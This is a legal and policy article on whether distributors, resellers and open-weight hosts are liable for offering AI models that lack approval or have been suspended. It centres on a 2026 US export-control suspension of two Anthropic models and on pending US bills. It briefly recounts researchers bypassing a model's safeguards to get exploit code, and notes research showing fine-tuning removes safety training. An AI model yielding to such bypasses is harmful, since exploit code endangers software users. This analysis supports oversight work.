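# Liability of distributors and resellers for offering unapproved AI models

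## Who stands between a model's developer and its users?

In public law, the liability of distributors and resellers for unapproved AI models concerns whether a government may punish a firm for offering a model that lacks a required official approval, if that firm did not build the model. The question arises wherever a government requires approval before release or orders a released model off the market. The developer is the obvious target, but other firms do much of the selling. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of the revenue of Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

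The developer is the firm that trains a model; EU law usually calls it the provider. A seller is any other firm that offers access to the model. Some sellers are cloud distributors, which offer other firms' models to their own customers, usually under a contract with the developer. Resellers buy access and sell it on. Hosts of open weights take models whose parameters the developer has published and run them for customers or offer them for download. A deployer uses a model in its own product or work. These roles overlap. For example, OpenAI both develops the GPT models and runs a store for products based on them (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025).

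### Five routes from developer to user

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights. To answer a request, a computer loads the weights and runs the user's text through them, which is called inference. The firm that runs the computer can stop the answers, as can any firm that passes the request along or issues the credentials the computer requires. The table shows the usual position on each route. It splits the cloud route in two because the big cloud companies sell models under two different arrangements.

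| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can cut off access | Who knows the customer | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud distributor runs the model | Cloud company, as well as the developer | Cloud company; the developer by contract | Cloud company; the developer in part | Cloud company bills, keeps a fee, passes on the rest |
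| Cloud distributor bills, developer runs the model | Developer, sometimes on the cloud company's machines | Either | Both | As above |
| Reseller or routing service | Developer or cloud company | Reseller, or its supplier | Often the reseller alone | Reseller, which pays its supplier |
| Host of open weights | Host, and anyone else with a copy | Each host, for its own copy | Host, if it runs the model | Host; the developer perhaps nothing |
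| Product built on the model | Developer or cloud company | Product maker, or its supplier | Product maker | Product maker, which pays its supplier |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. With the developer's own API, the customer's software sends requests to servers that the developer runs, and those servers send back the answers. A regulator that wants the model stopped therefore needs to contact only one firm.

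When a developer offers its model through Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, AWS has real control too. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS keeps a separate account for each model developer in every region where Bedrock runs, and copies the developer's software into it. The developer cannot enter the account or read the logs or customers' prompts. Anthropic does keep contractual rights. Its customer terms of August 2025, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, let it suspend a customer, or end the contract at once, where it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. But because only AWS can enter the accounts that hold the running copy, AWS would presumably have to carry out the shutdown. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also suspend customers itself if they break its rules or the developer's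 usage policy and then fail to answer its questions or correct their behavior.

Knowledge of the customer is less clearly divided between AWS and Anthropic. AWS has the account and billing details. Customers must also fill in a usage form before first using an Anthropic model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), though one form from a company's management account covers all its member accounts. Anthropic sees much more when customers use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its most capable models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can use these models only if they agree to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which may keep them for up to 30 days.

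AWS also sells a version of Claude for which AWS handles login and billing while Anthropic runs the model and collects each new customer's name, country and intended use at sign-up, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Either firm could shut a customer out, AWS by refusing the login and Anthropic by refusing the request. Microsoft sells Claude in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes Anthropic as the operator even where the model runs on Microsoft's hardware, while the customer pays through Microsoft's marketplace. Microsoft may pass billing, usage and contact details to Anthropic, according to a reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum. Yet Microsoft itself runs the OpenAI models it sells on the same cloud, as InfoQ (2026) reported, and Google Cloud offers both a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed version of Claude. A regulator therefore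 has to look at the particular offer, not just the cloud company, to tell who can shut a customer out.

AWS names Anthropic as the seller of Claude on Bedrock, although AWS runs the model and bills the customer. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which covers only AWS and Google, directs customers to pay the cloud company at rates that Anthropic sets. The cloud company is therefore more like an agent on commission than a shop selling its own stock. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put the commission at about 16 cents in the dollar for 2025, or roughly $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales. A law that penalised only "the seller", as named in the contract, would not apply to AWS for sales of Claude on Bedrock.

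Resellers are further removed from the model's weights. A reseller opens an account with a developer or a cloud company and lets its own customers send requests through it. A routing service is a reseller with many such accounts, and it forwards each request to whichever supplier the customer or the software picks. The supplier sees the reseller's account but may know nothing about the reseller's customers. Anthropic's Bedrock terms forbid resale without its approval but expressly allow a customer to build Claude into products for its own users. A chat window with a new logo and a monthly fee could be read as either such a product or resale, so a penalty for resellers would need a definition of resale that settles such cases.

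When a developer releases a model's weights openly, other companies can supply the model without the developer's involvement. AWS names itself as the seller of the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, and refers customers to Alibaba's published licences. Alibaba cannot recall the weights it has released. If AWS stopped running Qwen, other hosts could continue, as could any firm with the weights and enough hardware. Download hubs differ from these hosts because they supply the weights and users run the model themselves. The largest hub, Hugging Face, reportedly held over 900,000 models by the time Williams and colleagues wrote, many apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

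The last route is through a finished product, such as a coding tool or a customer-service assistant, whose maker buys access from a developer or a cloud company. The supplier can use its contract to end that access, but this can be slow. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, the new owner of the coding tool Cursor, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gave distrust of the new owner as the reason and cited a clause that let OpenAI cancel after a change of control. OpenAI chose to give the longest notice the contract provided, about eleven weeks. Even after the cut-off, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys, as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) observed. OpenAI never cut off the supply, but extended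 the deadline and in December agreed to a new contract with tighter conditions on use, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

### Permission before release

Premarket authorisation bars anyone from offering a product until a public body has approved it. Most countries treat new prescription drugs this way. A notification rule is less strict. The developer tells the authority what it is about to release, perhaps some weeks ahead, and may proceed unless the authority objects. Voluntary testing is less strict still. The developer agrees to let a government laboratory test its model, but keeps the legal right to release it whatever the laboratory finds. An order to withdraw applies to a model already on the market whose release was lawful at the time, as when the US suspended Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

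Under premarket authorisation, a model cannot be sold until the authority approves it, so a careful seller wants to see the approval before listing the model. Where the authority can only order withdrawals, a seller can list a model without approval but has to watch for orders and act on them quickly. Under a notification rule, a seller could be at fault only if the law required it to check the developer's paperwork. Voluntary testing creates no duty for a seller to breach.

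### How a model comes to be unapproved

An unapproved model is one that a firm offers without a required approval, or after an order suspending it. The simplest case is a model that its developer never submitted for approval. A seller then has no decision to look up, and the developer may be a foreign company that published the weights without considering the rule. If the authority has refused approval and publishes its refusals, a seller that lists the model anyway has little excuse.

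Suspension is harder on sellers that mean to comply. The model was lawful until it was suspended, and customers have already built it into their systems. Someone has to decide how many hours a distributor gets before continued service becomes an offence.

An authority might also approve a model only for some customers, such as hospitals or vetted security firms. Selling the same model could then be lawful or unlawful depending on the buyer, so sellers would need to know who is buying. Developers already restrict access for their own reasons. Anthropic, for example, lists its Mythos models on Microsoft's cloud as having limited availability. A public rule of this kind would burden resellers most, because their suppliers often cannot see who the final customer is.

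The remaining case is a model that someone altered after approval. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) removed a model's safety training at relatively low cost and left its abilities largely intact. They also report that fine-tuning to improve a model typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Even ordinary, harmless training data unintentionally weakened the safeguards. The developer, the host or a customer may alter the model, and it may keep its old name. An approval regime therefore has to specify how large a change ends the approval and who must report it. A separate difficulty is whether a seller could detect the change.

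### The vocabulary of liability

Suppose that a country requires approval for powerful models, and that a cloud company lists one, call it Alder, which has none.

If the law forbids anyone to offer an unapproved model, a cloud company that offers one is directly liable. If the law binds only the developer, the cloud company might still be secondarily liable for helping the developer break it. Gatekeeper liability means punishing a third party because it could have blocked a violation by withholding its service. A legislature can write it as either direct or secondary liability.

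Strict liability applies regardless of knowledge or carelessness. If Alder's developer had shown the cloud company a forged approval good enough to fool an expert, the cloud company would still pay the fine. Under a knowledge standard, it would pay only if it knew, or should have known, that the approval was missing. The phrase "should have known" matters because a firm that never opened the regulator's public list of approved models could hardly plead ignorance of what was on it.

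A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it took specified steps. For example, the law might protect any seller that checked the list on the day it first offered Alder, kept a record of the check and removed the model within a day of an official notice. This appeals to sellers because they can read the steps in advance and don't have to guess what a court will later call reasonable.

Penalties are civil or criminal. A civil penalty is usually a fine that an agency or court imposes, such as a fixed amount for each day Alder stayed on sale. In common-law countries, the authority normally has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. A criminal penalty requires a prosecution and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it can include prison for individuals, such as a manager who forged Alder's approval. A single statute could impose strict-liability civil fines on the firms that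 run a model, excuse resellers that kept to a safe harbour, and reserve prosecution for people who knew about the violation.

All of these penalties punish the offer itself. Compensation is separate and goes to an injured person, who normally has to prove a loss and show that the defendant's conduct caused it. If Alder ran for six weeks and hurt nobody, the cloud company could owe a fine but no damages. A seller could also owe damages for a loss caused by an approved model while facing no fine for selling without permission. In some legal systems, though, a court may treat a missing approval as evidence of carelessness when a victim sues.

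Contracts also limit what users can recover from the developer. In the Bedrock terms, Anthropic promises to defend customers only against claims that their paid use of Claude infringes someone's intellectual property, which does not cover a regulator's fine for offering an unapproved model. The same terms exclude liability for losses that follow from a suspension of service, and for most other claims they cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that built its product on Claude and then paid such a fine would probably bear most of it alone. What AWS itself could recover from Anthropic would depend on the contract between the two companies.

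## What happened when the US suspended two released models?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market three days after their release. No federal statute required approval before release, so the Commerce Department used export law, which governs what American firms may send abroad. This was the first use of export controls to withdraw a commercial AI product rather than hardware, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The department addressed its order to Anthropic, although cloud companies were also selling the models.

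### Eighteen days offline

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. According to S&P Global (2026), a developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would also get the model early. The order disclaimed any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes this clause, which covered distribution as well as release.

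Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, citing a person close to the company, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its launch.

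Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or pull it. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor. It later reported that, in its own tests, weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

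Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's own staff in the US, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

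The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that one narrow finding was not enough reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a statutory process with clear rules.

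Two weeks later, in a letter of June 26, Lutnick eased the control on Mythos 5. He exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, a list of approved organisations and those organisations' foreign employees, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the restriction on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Any cloud company serving Mythos 5 to foreign users would have had to track any changes.

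Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

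### An order in a private letter

Commerce can control a technology by publishing a rule or, without publishing one, by sending an "is-informed" letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export rules, confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letters do not need the formal sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications. The Anthropic letter did not go through interagency review.

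A cloud company that sells another firm's model cannot look up a confidential letter sent to that firm. Bloomberg published the text on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so for four days sellers without their own source in government had to rely on Anthropic's description and press reports. Another option, suggested by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026), was for BIS to publish a control with technical thresholds in a category it keeps for newly controlled items. Sellers could at least compare a model with those thresholds.

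Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps that the Act requires before such a control.

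The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that finds and exploits software flaws could plausibly interest such users. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground.

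### Is an answer from a model an export?

Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports, and it is doubtful that answering a prompt is one. The rules cover sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Someone who uses Fable 5 through an API receives only text, not the weights or source code.

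BIS had long treated comparable services as outside its rules. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

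One of two answers Commerce could have given is that access to a model might gradually give away its technology through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a second model on the replies. But as the Harvard Law Review essay argued, the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. It is hard to see why a similar possibility should turn ordinary use of a model into a release.

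Rozenshtein raised the other answer, that some outputs might themselves be controlled technology. An output that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks could be "information necessary" to develop a controlled item, and nobody would then need to show that the model itself had moved. But Lutnick restricted the models and did not identify any particular outputs. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer, still found the government's case persuasive, because officials who fear a leak of dangerous capabilities are wise to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good reason for Commerce to have such a power, but it does not show that the export rules granted it, and the objectors had the better argument on the wording of those rules.

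Rozenshtein considered model weights most clearly suited to export control, but he added that the weights of a model served over an API never leave Anthropic's servers. On Amazon Bedrock they do, because each region has its own copy. AWS (2026) launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in Virginia and Stockholm, so a copy had presumably reached Sweden before the order. Sending another copy abroad after June 12 would have been much easier to call an export than sending a model's answer. The Stockholm copy was already abroad, so its use would have raised the dispute over remote access again. Export law might therefore have been a greater risk for a distributor that placed copies around the world than for a developer that kept the weights in its own country.

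### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government over the suspension on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. It also argued that the model and its outputs were informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from such controls.

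Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. It dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Commerce lifted the controls, as Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether remote access to a model is an export.

Legion's staff also illustrate a practical problem for sellers. A cloud company could have seen from Legion's address that the firm was in California, but to enforce the order as written, it would have needed to know the nationality of each person using the account.

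### What the order meant for sellers

AWS shut the models off on Bedrock at Anthropic's request. In a June 12 status notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. A separate Reuters brief, *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, confirms the wording. So Commerce ordered Anthropic to act, and Anthropic asked AWS, which controlled the running copies. The evidence for Google and Microsoft is indirect. On June 30 Anthropic promised to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which implies that all three had stopped offering Fable 5 but does not show who switched it off on Google's and Microsoft's platforms, or how quickly.

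*The Fable Fiasco*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, objected that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port or a numbered shipment of chips. The few companies that ran Fable 5 were chokepoints, however, and all of them appear to have cooperated. The objection is much stronger for models with open weights.

If AWS had kept Fable 5 running, it would not clearly have broken the licence requirement itself, because Lutnick had told Anthropic, not AWS, to get a licence. BIS could have closed this gap by sending AWS its own letter. Without one, prosecutors would have had to argue secondary liability. Section 4819 of Title 50 makes it a crime to wilfully violate an export order, or to wilfully conspire in or cause a violation, as prosecutors explained in a Justice Department complaint in an unrelated case. "Wilfully" usually means the defendant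 knew the conduct was unlawful.

AWS could not have claimed to be unaware of the directive, since its own notice mentioned it. If AWS had kept selling by agreement with Anthropic, the most obvious charge would have been conspiracy. If it had ignored Anthropic's request, a charge would have been harder to frame, because Anthropic would have been trying to comply and AWS had no order of its own. In either case, AWS could have argued that answering prompts is not an export. A reseller that had not heard about the directive would have been safer from a criminal charge, and it could not have kept selling the models once its supplier cut the connection.

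Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, gave more demanding advice to companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products. In the National Law Review (2026), it suggested that they find every tool able to call either model, including through old model names and automatic fallbacks, and consider disabling or rerouting it. The firm was concerned that a company might itself make a deemed export if its software passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. It also recommended checking whether a cloud service or secondary platform was still forwarding requests, and recording when access stopped and which model took over.

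This advice was precautionary, since Anthropic had already turned the models off and no published order required its customers to act. But Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of Lutnick's letter, any firm offering AI services to foreign users might need licences. On a narrower reading, Commerce was concerned only with models whose outputs could help an attacker.

Amazon's own researchers found the bypass, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took concerns about the safeguards to the White House before Lutnick wrote. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress, and said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation. Meanwhile, AWS sold Fable 5 until Anthropic asked it to stop. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its motives would be hard to determine. The episode matters for the design of penalties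 because a distributor may find a fault after launch and tell the authorities. Punishing sellers for offering a model they knew to be faulty would discourage them from looking for faults, whereas punishing them for ignoring a missing approval or a suspension order would not.

### Security measure or licensing system?

Supporters of the order could call it an emergency response to a specific danger. Someone had bypassed a safeguard on a model with unusual hacking abilities. According to Sacks, officials first asked for a voluntary fix and used export law as a last resort. The controls ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had a filter aimed at the reported technique.

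Critics saw the suspension as a licensing system that Congress had never passed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials had wanted the models off the market for everyone, Americans included, and had picked export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down completely. Critics also suspected a grudge, because the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If those reports were right, they count against both the security explanation and the licensing one, since a consistent security policy or a general licensing system would have covered those models too.

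Later events made the critics' description more accurate. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they skipped the voluntary path. The Center for American Progress called these steps together de facto licensing. Officials may well have feared the bypass, but their actions may still have taught developers to ask permission.

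But this licensing, if it can be called that, applied to developers. A cloud company that listed an unreviewed model broke no published rule. It faced a risk only after BIS had sent a letter, and perhaps only if the letter was addressed to the cloud company itself. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so distributors cannot tell whether they are expected to do anything under it, such as hold back a model until its review is over. Several senators wrote to ask for details, and members of Congress have since introduced bills to govern such interventions.

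## Whom would US bills and state laws penalise?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law that lets the government block or withdraw an AI model. Members of Congress and one developer had drafted several such laws, and almost all put the duties on developers. Whether a seller could also face a penalty depends on details such as how a bill defines "deploy" and whom its orders bind.

To compare the bills and laws, suppose that the government orders Alder's developer to stop offering the model, but three other firms keep offering it. A cloud distributor runs Alder under a contract with the developer. A reseller buys access from the distributor. An independent host runs its own copy of the weights, which the developer published before the order.

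### Suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the fullest rules on withdrawing a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would not need approval before releasing a model, but the largest would have to hire licensed outside assessors to review how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks the assessment rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Firms that sell the developer's models would not owe this fine.

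Section 8, the bill's emergency provision, could affect sellers. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Secretary could limit the restriction to some customers or "channels of access", so an order might block access through cloud platforms but leave the developer's own API open.

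An order takes effect when Commerce serves it on the developer. It binds the developer, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns (firms that take over their business or rights). It also binds any other person who, "with actual notice of the order, acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. Anyone bound by the order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A wilful violation is a crime that carries a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The criminal clause also covers anyone who wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation.

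The government could collect the civil penalty from the developer without proving fault, but it would have to prove that an outsider, such as a reseller, had actual notice. The usual knowledge standard also makes a firm liable if it should have known. This clause therefore protects sellers more, and a reseller that doesn't follow the news would be safer under it than one that does.

### Who acts "in concert"?

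The clause closely follows Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which determines whom a court's injunction binds. Rule 65 covers outsiders who have actual notice of the injunction and are in "active concert or participation" with a party. It is meant to stop a party from using others to do what the court has forbidden, and it does not bind outsiders who act independently. The FRONTIER Act omits "active". A court could read the omission as a deliberate widening, or it could treat the two phrases as equivalent because the rest of the wording is so similar.

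If the cloud distributor and the developer agreed to keep Alder running, the distributor would almost certainly be acting in concert with the developer, because it runs the model and shares the revenue.

The bill is harder to apply if the developer obeys the order and asks the cloud company to stop offering the model, but the cloud company refuses. The government could argue that the cloud company is still taking part in a deployment the developer began, under a contract that remains in force. The cloud company would reply that it cannot be acting in concert with a firm whose instructions it is defying. The wording favours the cloud company, because the bill requires concert with the developer or a related firm, and taking part in the deployment is not enough by itself. Such a refusal may be unlikely, given that AWS removed Fable 5 when Anthropic asked, but a bill meant for emergencies should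 probably not rely on cloud companies to comply voluntarily.

Investing in an AI company would not by itself bring a cloud company under the order either. The bill defines affiliates by control, so Amazon's large stake in Anthropic would make Amazon an affiliate only if it gave Amazon control of the company.

The reseller is one step further from the developer because it deals with the cloud company. An outsider is covered only if it acts in concert with certain firms, and the cloud company is not one of them. The government would therefore have to argue that the reseller takes part in the developer's deployment through the cloud company. It would seldom need to make that argument, since the reseller has nothing to sell once its supplier cuts off access.

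The independent host is the least likely to be bound, because it may never have dealt with Alder's developer and it copied the weights when publishing them was lawful. A host that had planned the launch with the developer, or that shared revenue with it, would be more likely to be bound. An order could stop the developer from publishing the weights again, but the clause is least likely to cover the firms best able to keep a suspended model available.

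### Altered copies and models trained on them

Section 8 extends an order to any model made by altering the named model's weights. Its examples include fine-tuning, merging the model with another, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. An order also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The Secretary can narrow either extension in the order.

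These provisions extend an order to more models without binding more people. If a host sells its own fine-tuned version of Alder, the order covers that version, but the host breaks the order only if it acts in concert with Alder's developer or a related firm. The same applies to a rival that trains a new model on Alder's answers. The provisions mainly prevent the developer from selling Alder under a new name or training and selling a near copy, and prevent a cloud company from helping it do so.

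Commerce might instead try to treat the host as a developer and serve an order on it directly. The bill's 10²⁶ threshold counts the computing used in a model's original training plus any used in later fine-tuning. On one reading, all of Alder's computing therefore counts towards the total of a host that fine-tunes it. On the other, which seems more natural, the host is not a frontier developer, because it must itself have trained a model "using" that much computing and a fine-tuning run uses only a small part of it. The text leaves room for both.

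### Forty-five days, then ninety

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow that. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

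Commerce must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders, and section 8 does not require it to notify the cloud companies that carry the model. For up to 45 days, a seller might therefore have to rely on the developer or the press for news of a provisional order, much as sellers did after Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026. The actual-notice requirement would protect an uninformed seller from a fine, but it would also leave the model on sale until the seller learned of the order.

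A seller would also have few ways to fight an order. Only the developer can ask for an expedited hearing or apply to have the order lifted. When the government sues for a penalty, the defendant cannot dispute the validity of a final order. A cloud company could perhaps challenge a final order itself in the federal court in Washington, but it would have to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

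Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether this would have prevented the June suspension, because Lutnick relied on export-control grounds instead.

### The 2024 bill and its definition of "deploy"

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* came closer to premarket authorisation. Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced it on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. A developer would have had to run a government-designed evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, notify a new office in the Commerce Department, and send it the results. The office could have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment if the developer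 had not done enough to reduce those risks.

As written, the bill required the developer to give notice and allowed for a veto, but it did not expressly require the developer to wait for the answer. Later regulations might have added that requirement.

Section 9 provided that "no person may deploy" a prohibited model, but the bill defined "deploy" as an action by the model's developer to release it, sell it or provide access to it outside the developer's own custody. A cloud distributor, reseller or independent host that kept selling a prohibited model was therefore not deploying it, so the ban did not cover any of the three firms selling Alder. Only the developer risked the main penalties of up to ten years in prison for a knowing violation and fines of up to $1 million a day.

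General federal criminal law punishes anyone who knowingly helps another person commit a federal crime, so a cloud company that helped the developer evade a ban could still have faced prosecution. A host acting alone could not have been prosecuted, because the developer would have committed no crime for it to assist.

The bill counted anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer. A host that sold Alder unaltered would have had no duties under the bill, but a host that first fine-tuned it, even to make it safer, would have had to evaluate its version and notify the office. This would have given hosts a reason to leave a dangerous model unaltered.

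Section 8 of the Romney bill would have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud companies that rent out basic computing power to follow identification standards when they dealt with foreign persons. They would have had to record each customer's name, its beneficial owners and the place of use, and to report customers who might threaten national security. Companies that failed to comply could also have been fined up to $1 million a day. A cloud company could therefore have faced a large fine for failing to identify a foreign customer, but none for selling a model that the government had banned. The sponsors seem to have worried more about who might train a dangerous model on rented machines than about who might resell one.

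The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is stricter about entry to the market. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. As in Romney's bill, the duty to submit to testing falls on developers, not sellers, although a seller could have a product that its supplier was not allowed to release.

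### Could a cloud company be an "operator"?

The AI Kill Switch Act might apply to the biggest sellers directly. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require covered companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company could owe up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day if it ignored an emergency order, which is twice the daily maximum for a violation under the FRONTIER Act.

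Coverage depends on two tests. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If "operator" includes a company that runs someone else's model, the cloud distributor could qualify, depending on what counts as "earned". The cloud companies' combined commission on sales of Claude in 2025 was less than $500 million, so none would have passed on commission alone. If the bill counts everything customers paid, which totalled more than four times the threshold, a large distributor might well pass. Most resellers and independent hosts would be too small on either measure.

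The revenue test might also exclude new models. A model on sale for three days, as Fable 5 was when Commerce intervened, has no revenue from the previous year. Unless the bill treats successive models as one system, a shutdown order might be unavailable during the first months after release, when users are still discovering what the model can do.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

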